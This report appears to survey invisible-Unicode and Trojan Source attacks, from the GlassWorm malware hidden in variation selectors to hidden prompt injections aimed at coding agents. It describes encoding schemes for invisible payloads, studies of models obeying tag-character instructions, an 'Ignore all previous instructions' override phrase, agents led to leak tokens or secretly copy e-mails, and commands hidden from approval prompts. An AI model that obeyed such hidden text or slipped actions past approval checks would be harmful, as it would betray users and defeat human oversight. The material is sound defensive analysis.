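| Cyrillic letter in a function name | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The script misses variation selectors because Unicode classes them as marks that attach to another character, not as format characters. Curl's 2025 ban on most non-ASCII text would catch everything in the table, but few projects with international contributors could accept that rule.

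### Checks in lint and review tools

Several general tools have added similar checks. Pylint, a Python linter, has `bidirectional-unicode`, which is on by default. Bandit, a Python security scanner, has test B613. ESLint, the most common JavaScript linter, has a security plug-in that includes `detect-bidi-characters` in its recommended settings. Each check covers only the files its tool reads, so a project that runs Bandit still needs another tool to check its `Makefile`.

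By default, the scanner *unicop* allows any character except bidi control characters in comments and strings, and only ASCII elsewhere in the code. It would reject the Cyrillic letter in `sayHello` but allow a Russian comment. Programmers who want Russian variable names have to change the settings.

Review tools can run the same kind of search on a proposed change. Review Board's *Add a code safety checker for some trojan source code attacks* (2022) describes a check for bidirectional text and zero-width spaces that puts a banner above the change. The check covers the split comment ending, which both 2021 rules miss.

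### Malicious use since November 2021

There is little evidence that attackers have used bidi reordering in real source code since the disclosure. Reports on GlassWorm, the largest known campaign to hide malware with Unicode, describe invisible payloads but no reordered code. Attackers may still have used the technique, since a successful attack would be hard to notice and GitHub's search ended in October 2021, before the attack was public.

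GlassWorm hides a second program inside what looks like an empty string, rather than reordering code. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) explains that a short piece of visible JavaScript turns the hidden characters back into ordinary text and runs the result.

The hidden text consists of variation selectors, in the ranges U+FE00 to U+FE0F (16 code points) and U+E0100 to U+E01EF (240 code points). Together they total 256, the number of values a byte can have, so each byte of the malware can become one invisible character. The letter a, for example, has the byte value 97 and becomes U+E0151. Characters in the second range take four bytes each in UTF-8, so a hidden script of 1,000 ASCII letters takes up about 4,000 bytes in a string that looks empty.

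### The GlassWorm campaign

Makari's employer, the security company Aikido, first found hidden payloads in packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, in March 2025. In October, Koi Security reported the same technique in extensions for VS Code and related editors, and named the malware GlassWorm. It listed 13 extensions from Open VSX, a registry run by the Eclipse Foundation, and one from Microsoft's own marketplace.

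The malware stole passwords and access tokens for npm, GitHub and Git, and targeted 49 cryptocurrency wallet extensions. It also let the attackers access infected computers remotely and route other traffic through them.

Koi called the malware a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) disputes this, saying the malware stole credentials that could help the attackers reach more accounts but did not spread on its own. The foundation also thought the reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of victims, because bots and the attackers had inflated the count.

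The foundation considered the incident closed on 21 October, but Koi Security (2025) found three more infected extensions on 6 November. Koi counted their roughly 10,000 downloads as infections, which has the same weakness as the earlier figure. A partial list of victims that Koi found on the attackers' server is better evidence. It includes dozens of developers and organisations, among them a government body in the Middle East.

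The attackers had also compromised GitHub repositories, and between 3 and 9 March 2026 they compromised many more, including projects from Wasmer and from the organisation behind the coding tool OpenCode. A search for the visible decoding code returned at least 151 repositories, and Makari notes that others had already been deleted. The malicious commits also contained small, believable changes, such as bug fixes and new version numbers. Makari suspects that the attackers used AI to write these changes or reused earlier commits.

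Other counts are higher because they cover more than the hidden-text technique. OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* combines several companies' reports and counts more than 430 compromised projects in one campaign. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) reports over 300 GitHub repositories.

On 26 May 2026 CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, cut off the four channels through which the attackers controlled infected computers. One channel stored server addresses in transactions on the Solana blockchain, where nobody could delete them. Malicious extensions continued to appear after the takedown. *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) reported two more in October, both colour themes linked to GlassWorm, with thousands of installations between them.

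### Which warnings applied to GlassWorm

The defences built for Trojan Source mostly check for the nine bidi control characters, so GitHub's 2021 banner and checks like those in Rust and GCC did not apply to variation selectors. Displaying code token by token would not reveal variation selectors either, because they do not change the order of text.

Warnings about invisible characters in general were more relevant, and GitHub's 2025 warning about hidden Unicode text may have covered these characters. VS Code can make variation selectors visible, so Makari's claim that the characters display as nothing in virtually every editor, terminal and review tool is probably too broad. But people who install an extension seldom open its source code, so a warning in the editor would not have reached most of them.

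The code that decodes and runs the invisible payload remains visible in the editor, which Koi's description of disappearing code also leaves out. A reviewer who saw a program decode an apparently empty string and execute the result would have good reason to reject it. Makari used the visible code to find the 151 repositories.

Scanners can also look for the hidden part. They could report long runs of variation selectors with little risk of a false alarm, because each selector in legitimate text follows a visible character. A ban on all variation selectors would raise many false alarms, because U+FE0F follows many emoji and the second range selects forms of Chinese characters.

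Attackers also use invisible characters outside source code. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported phishing e-mails that used tag characters to split words such as "funding" and evade filters. The volume peaked at 2.37 million messages in a day.

### Easier methods

Most of this record supports Cox's claim that attackers have easier methods than Trojan Source. According to CrowdStrike, GlassWorm's operators used stolen credentials to replace the contents of repositories directly, so they didn't need to get a change past a reviewer. They also published imitations of popular extensions and put malware in the scripts that run when someone installs a package, and none of these methods requires reordered code.

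Other attackers have hidden malicious code without using invisible Unicode. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that recorded millions of downloads. Its malicious code ran when a program used the package, rather than in the installation scripts that security tools often check.

The attacks found since disclosure give less support to Cox's preferred remedy, careful review with better display tools, because a review tool cannot warn about a change that never goes through review. After the first wave of GlassWorm, the Eclipse Foundation promised shorter-lived access tokens and automatic scanning at publication, which address the attack more directly.

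The known cases are also a biased sample. GlassWorm infected many computers and contacted outside servers, which gave security companies several ways to find it. Someone who used a reordered line to disable one security check in one project would leave far fewer traces. The known cases are therefore better evidence of what attackers do on a large scale than of what a patient attacker might do to a single, carefully reviewed target.

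## Language models that read repository text, 2024 to 2026

Language models now read much of the text in software repositories. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes agents on GitHub that sort new issues, review pull requests, answer contributors and write whole changes. An agent here is a program that lets a language model use tools, for example to read files or run commands. Many of these agents hold an access token for the repository, and many start work as soon as any GitHub user opens an issue.

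GlassWorm's invisible payloads did nothing until visible JavaScript decoded them. Hidden text can reach a language model without a decoder, because the model's input is the stored text rather than what appears on screen.

### From code points to model tokens

A language model processes numbers. Software called a tokenizer first splits the text into model tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with its number from a fixed list. It goes through the characters in logical order. Nothing in this process draws glyphs or applies the bidirectional algorithm. (An agent that works from screenshots is an exception, since it gets the same picture as a person.)

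Many tokenizers build their tokens from UTF-8 bytes. If the vocabulary has no token for a rare character, the tokenizer uses tokens for its bytes, so the character is preserved. A right-to-left override is three bytes long, so it takes at most three tokens. A common word such as `return` usually takes one token, but it splits into several if it contains a zero-width space or a Cyrillic letter.

Invisible characters also tend to reach a model intact. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes using 121 of them to mark documents, so that writers could later check whether someone had trained a model on their work. All ten tokenizers tested, including those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, recognised the marks. The marks survived posting on four websites, including GitHub and Wikipedia, and six standard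 procedures for cleaning training data. The public chat pages of ChatGPT, Le Chat and DeepSeek did not filter them out. Models trained on marked documents could reproduce the invisible sequences.

### One line and two readers

The first line of the C attack shows how a reviewer and a model can receive different programs from one file:

```
Stored:     /*<RLO> } <LRI>if (isAdmin)<PDI> <LRI> begin admins only */
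Displayed:  /* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
```

The table follows the stored line from left to right.

| Stored text | What the reviewer sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| `/*` | The start of a comment | The start of a comment |
| RLO | Nothing | One or more tokens for U+202E |
| `}` | An opening brace at the end of the line | A closing brace inside the comment |
| `if (isAdmin)`, between LRI and PDI | A working test | The same words, still inside the comment |
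| `begin admins only`, after another LRI | The whole text of the comment | More text in the same comment |
| `*/` | The end of the comment, before the `if` | The end of the comment, after everything else |

The model receives the same text as the compiler, so it has enough information to work out that the program prints "You are an admin." for everyone. If a reviewer asked the model for a summary, a correct one would contradict the code as displayed on screen, and the reviewer might then look for the reason.

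A model does not apply a language's grammar as a compiler does, so it can misread a line of code. The words `if (isAdmin)` and `begin admins only` both suggest that the program checks whether the user is an admin. To give a useful warning, the model must summarize the code correctly and also connect the control characters with what a person would see on the screen.

Other tricks divide the readers differently. A message in tag characters, for example, can reach the model alone.

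| Trick | Reviewer | Compiler | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidi control characters in a code comment | Sees a false program | Builds the true program | Receives the true program and the control characters |
| Look-alike function name | Sees one name | Finds two names | Receives two names, as different model tokens |
| Message in tag characters in a code comment | Sees nothing | Discards the message | Receives the whole message |
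| Message in an HTML comment in a README file | Sees nothing on the web page | Never opens the file | Receives the whole message |

An HTML comment is a note in a page's markup that a browser does not display. It consists of ordinary visible characters in the stored file, so the code hosts' Unicode warnings do not flag it.

### The 2024 test of GPT models

In December 2024, *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, 2024) reported an early test of models on altered code. The researchers applied the four kinds of change from *Bad Characters* to JavaScript solutions from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They gave a model the code and a description of the exercise, then asked it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the two matched. The description always belonged to the code, so they counted only "Yes" as correct.

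The researchers tested three OpenAI models on 300 pairs of code and description. They altered between 20% and 100% of the characters, starting from the beginning of the code. For homoglyphs, the percentage refers only to characters with a suitable look-alike, so those samples contained fewer changes. The table gives the share of "Yes" answers at the lowest and highest levels of alteration.

| Change | Altered share | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
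|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 20% | 72.7% | 46.3% | 0.7% |
| Reordering | 100% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 2.3% |
| Invisible characters | 20% | 65.7% | 66.3% | 1.3% |
| Invisible characters | 100% | 47.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Deletions | 20% | 60.3% | 34.7% | 0.7% |
| Deletions | 100% | 15.3% | 11.3% | 1.3% |
| Homoglyphs | 20% | 86.7% | 84.0% | 1.0% |
| Homoglyphs | 100% | 67.7% | 64.3% | 0.3% |

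The two GPT-3.5 models mostly did worse as the changes increased. GPT-4o answered "Yes" to only 51 of 6,000 altered prompts, and the kind and amount of change made almost no difference.

Wen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had added fixed safeguards to GPT-4o that detected special characters and forced a "No", but they concede that their design cannot show why the model gave that answer. The 51 exceptions are hard to reconcile with a fixed rule. A simpler explanation is that "No" is correct for the code in the file, which does not do what the description says because JavaScript cannot run code with reversed keywords or with a backspace after every few letters. "Yes" is correct only for the code as it appears on the reviewer's screen.

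The study included only matching pairs, so a model could have achieved the perfect scores on unaltered code by answering "Yes" every time.

The reordering test also differs from a Trojan Source attack. A simplified line shows the method:

```
Stored:     <RLO>;latot nruter
Displayed:  return total;
```

In this study, the screen shows a working program but the file contains nonsense. A Trojan Source attack uses a file containing a working program that differs from the one on screen. The study therefore measured how well models cope with garbled text, not whether they would notice a planted flaw. It is also unclear whether all the altered samples looked normal, because the published procedure reverses many lines at once, even though an override ends at each line break and mirrors brackets.

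### Hidden instructions and "Reverse CAPTCHA"

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, March 2026) used instructions that only software could read, and covers 8,308 outputs from five models. The title refers to the CAPTCHA, a test that people can pass and software is supposed to fail.

Graves wrote 30 trivia questions, each with a visible correct answer. Invisible characters in each question encoded an instruction to give a different answer. One version of the instruction used two zero-width characters as binary digits, and the other used tag characters. A model was counted as complying if its output contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

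Each model took the test with and without a tool for running Python code. Graves also varied how much help the model had. At one extreme, nothing in the prompt mentioned hidden text. At the other, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator of a model writes) explained exactly how to decode it. These are the rates of compliance across all levels of help:

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
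|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made a large difference because a model could write a short program to turn the code points into letters. Graves reports that most of the outputs that complied when the tool was available contained such a program.

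The two companies' models were most vulnerable to different encodings. With the tool and some help, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions but almost none of those in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters and 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suspects that differences in tokenizers or training data are the cause but did not test either explanation. An attacker who did not know which model would read a file could include the instruction in both encodings.

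The help matters as much as the tool. With neither, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no help, the rates were between 0% and 11%. An attacker who controls only a file in a repository cannot put help in the system prompt, so these lower rates are the better guide to that attack. Graves treats the high rates as a measure of what models can decode when told how. Those rates become more relevant if the attacker also controls other text that the agent trusts, such as a plug-in description.

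Some hidden instructions used the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", which is common in attacks on language models. Opus and GPT-5.2 complied less often with this wording than with a plain instruction (23.9% against 32.0% for Opus, and 6.1% against 11.8% for GPT-5.2), perhaps because their training had covered it. Sonnet complied more often, at 59.6% against 43.7%. But Graves used the phrase only with full decoding rules, and the figures for plain instructions seem to include tests with little or no help, so Sonnet's increase may come from the help rather than the wording.

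A wrong trivia answer is harmless, and a model that gives one might still refuse to reveal a password. The Claude models in the test are also several generations older than Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic (2026) added to its coding agent, Claude Code, in November 2026. The effect of the tool remains relevant because a coding agent can nearly always run code.

### Text that no compiler checks

The compiler defences of 2021 cover only the text a compiler reads, which excludes README files and the instruction files that tell an agent how to work on a project. Compilers don't read issues or review comments either, and a scanner that searches the repository's files misses these because they are not stored there as files. An agent may act on all of this text before anyone builds the program.

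Rust's lints only partly cover code comments. They do not check for tag characters, which cannot affect the compiled program from inside a comment but still reach a language model that is given the comment along with the code.

Attackers can also use visible instructions. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) introduces a test collection of 500 real README files, 100 each from projects in Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. The researchers added harmful instructions to the requirements or setup section, where users expect steps to follow. In 2025 other researchers showed that attackers could also hijack AI code editors through rules files, which set out how an assistant should behave in a project. According to Nakibly and Babo, these attacks had success rates of up to 84%.

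OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, used to copy the name of its current folder into the system prompt unchanged. An attacker who got it to run in a folder with line breaks or bidi control characters in the name could disrupt the structure of the prompt and add instructions. Version 2026.2.15 removes these characters before copying the name, according to OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software.

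Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 to find out how often people hide text for AI agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that the projects themselves ran. One looked like an ordinary bug report for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, but an HTML comment in it contained instructions for the project's own agent to expose an access token.

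They also searched the README files of the two million most popular repositories and found invisible Unicode in 1,777 of them, or 0.09%. They decoded every case by hand. Almost all were legitimate, such as emoji, Persian spelling and leftovers from copying and pasting. Some contained demonstrations by security researchers. The only instruction to an agent reading the file was a request to praise a particular contributor's work.

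This is good evidence that attackers rarely use invisible Unicode in README files. The evidence is weaker for issues and comments, where the search covered only HTML comments. Attackers have little reason to prefer Unicode there, because HTML comments hide text just as well on the web page and are too common to attract attention.

Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks to five models standing in for the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded after the researchers removed the HTML comments from the text.

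### Commands that differ from the approval prompt

Many agents ask a person for permission before they run a command. If the text shown in the prompt differs from the stored command that the computer runs, a person who gives permission approves a command they never saw.

Claude Code had a flaw of this kind until a release on 6 August 2026 fixed it. *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that padding a command with tabs or invisible Unicode characters could hide parts of it from the approval dialog. The same release fixed a related flaw that let a command hide parts of itself from the automatic permission checks. On 30 October, Anthropic stopped users from approving an action in Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions when they cannot read it in full, even if the only obstacle is a small terminal window.

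OpenClaw's developers fixed a whole series of mismatches in 2026:

- The macOS app asked for confirmation before it ran a message from a link, but displayed only the first 240 characters. Mondoo explains that an attacker could use white space to push the harmful part out of view. Version 2026.2.14 fixed this.
- OpenClaw removed spaces from the ends of words in a command before displaying it, but ran the original. In GCVE's *OpenClaw* (2026), this allows a program whose name ends in a space to run in place of the one on the screen. Version 2026.2.25 fixed this.
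- When one program started another, the prompt could show only the inner command. An attacker who controlled the outer program could then run code that the user had not seen. Since version 2026.3.11, an approval applies to the exact command, according to OSV.
- A command could include terminal control codes, which set things like colours and the position of the cursor. OSV's *OpenClaw has ACP CLI approval prompt ANSI escape sequence injection* (2026) rates this flaw as medium.
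- The prompt shortened very long commands. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), from July, warns that a user could approve a harmless beginning while the hidden end also ran.

In most of these cases, the software kept one version of a command for display and another to run. Only one OpenClaw fix, *Security: escape invisible exec approval format chars*, dealt directly with invisible Unicode. It makes the prompt show such characters as visible codes, so a zero-width space appears as `\u{200B}`.

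None of these reports describes an attack that reorders a command with bidi control characters. One reason may be that padding is easier. A command line usually treats a hundred spaces between two words like one space, whereas a control character becomes part of the word it touches. Attackers would have to put it in a comment or a string whose exact contents don't matter, as they would in source code.

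The risk remains where software passes text along unchanged. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested the Python software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. MCP lets a tool send the user a question. Their 521-character message, which included a right-to-left override and 450 blank characters, reached the user's program intact. That program could still make these characters visible before displaying the question, but the MCP software does not.

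Some companies let a second model approve actions in place of a person. This does not solve the problem if the second model also receives a misleading description. Kodathala and colleagues had an agent e-mail a report to the right person and secretly send a copy to an attacker. They asked 15 current models to approve the action. All 15 approved it when given the agent's own description, which left out the copy, but refused when given a summary that trusted software had produced from the actual command.

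Across all the attacks in that test, the trusted summary raised the models' detection rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The researchers did not test people, who may react differently.

The security company Adversa AI found that a malicious repository could take over a developer's computer after the developer approved what looked like copying a video file. The attack uses a symbolic link, a folder entry that points to a file somewhere else, so the copy overwrites a different file from the one shown in the approval prompt. It worked on coding agents from six companies, including Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot and Codex. Displaying every Unicode character exactly would not prevent this attack, because the prompt would also have to show where the link leads.

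### Removing, escaping or flagging characters

Before passing text to a model, software can remove suspicious characters, escape them (replace each with a visible code), or leave them in place and add a warning. The best choice depends on the character.

| Stored text | Remove | Escape | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The `isAdmin` line | The model gets the true program but no sign of a trick | The model gets the true program and can identify the control characters | The model gets the original line and a warning |
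| A message in tag characters | The message disappears | The message survives as a list of codes | The message still reaches the model unless the software stops |
| A Persian word with a non-joiner | The spelling changes | The word is hard to read | The word is intact, but the warning is a false alarm |

Removal works best against hidden messages, since a model cannot follow an instruction it never receives. Graves recommends removing tag characters and suspicious runs of zero-width characters, ideally in the tokenizer. Removing every zero-width character would damage text in Indian scripts and many emoji, so Graves advises filtering for patterns typical of hidden messages. Filters also need an exception for the tag characters in the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales.

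For reordered code, removal destroys the evidence, as it does in a scanner. The `isAdmin` line would reach the model like this:

```
/* } if (isAdmin)  begin admins only */
```

A model can still describe the program correctly, but the `if` now looks like a leftover comment. Nothing about it would prompt the model to warn the reviewer, whose screen still shows a working test.

Escaping, which GCC uses in its warnings, preserves that evidence for both the model and anyone checking its input, so it is the natural choice for approval prompts. It is riskier when the text contains a hidden message. In Graves's test, telling a model which code points were present was one of the kinds of help that raised compliance, and a long row of escaped tag characters gives the model much the same information.

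Flagging does the least damage to legitimate text, but it depends on a low rate of false alarms. Fewer than one README file in a thousand would trigger a warning about invisible Unicode, though nearly all the warnings would be false. HTML comments are much harder to handle. Even after Nakibly and Babo filtered out routine markers, 3.4% of issues, pull requests and comments contained hidden text. They used language models to sort it, then checked by hand the findings that did not come from project templates. Only 32 of the 1,019 items that the models labelled as attacks were real attacks.

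In Nakibly and Babo's replay, removing all HTML comments stopped every attack, but it would also remove the comments that many projects use to coordinate their own agents, for example to record that one of them has already taken on a task. They found 1,519 such comments in 178 projects. A project could avoid this problem by keeping only the comments written by its own members and tools, provided that the software checks the author's account and not just the wording, which anyone can copy.

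Agents that edit files also need access to the original text. A model that rewrites a file from a cleaned copy may drop a non-joiner from a Persian word or delete a directional mark that kept a line of Hebrew in order. It is safer to clean only the copy that the model reads, apply its edits to the stored file, and show the reviewer every invisible character that those edits add or remove.
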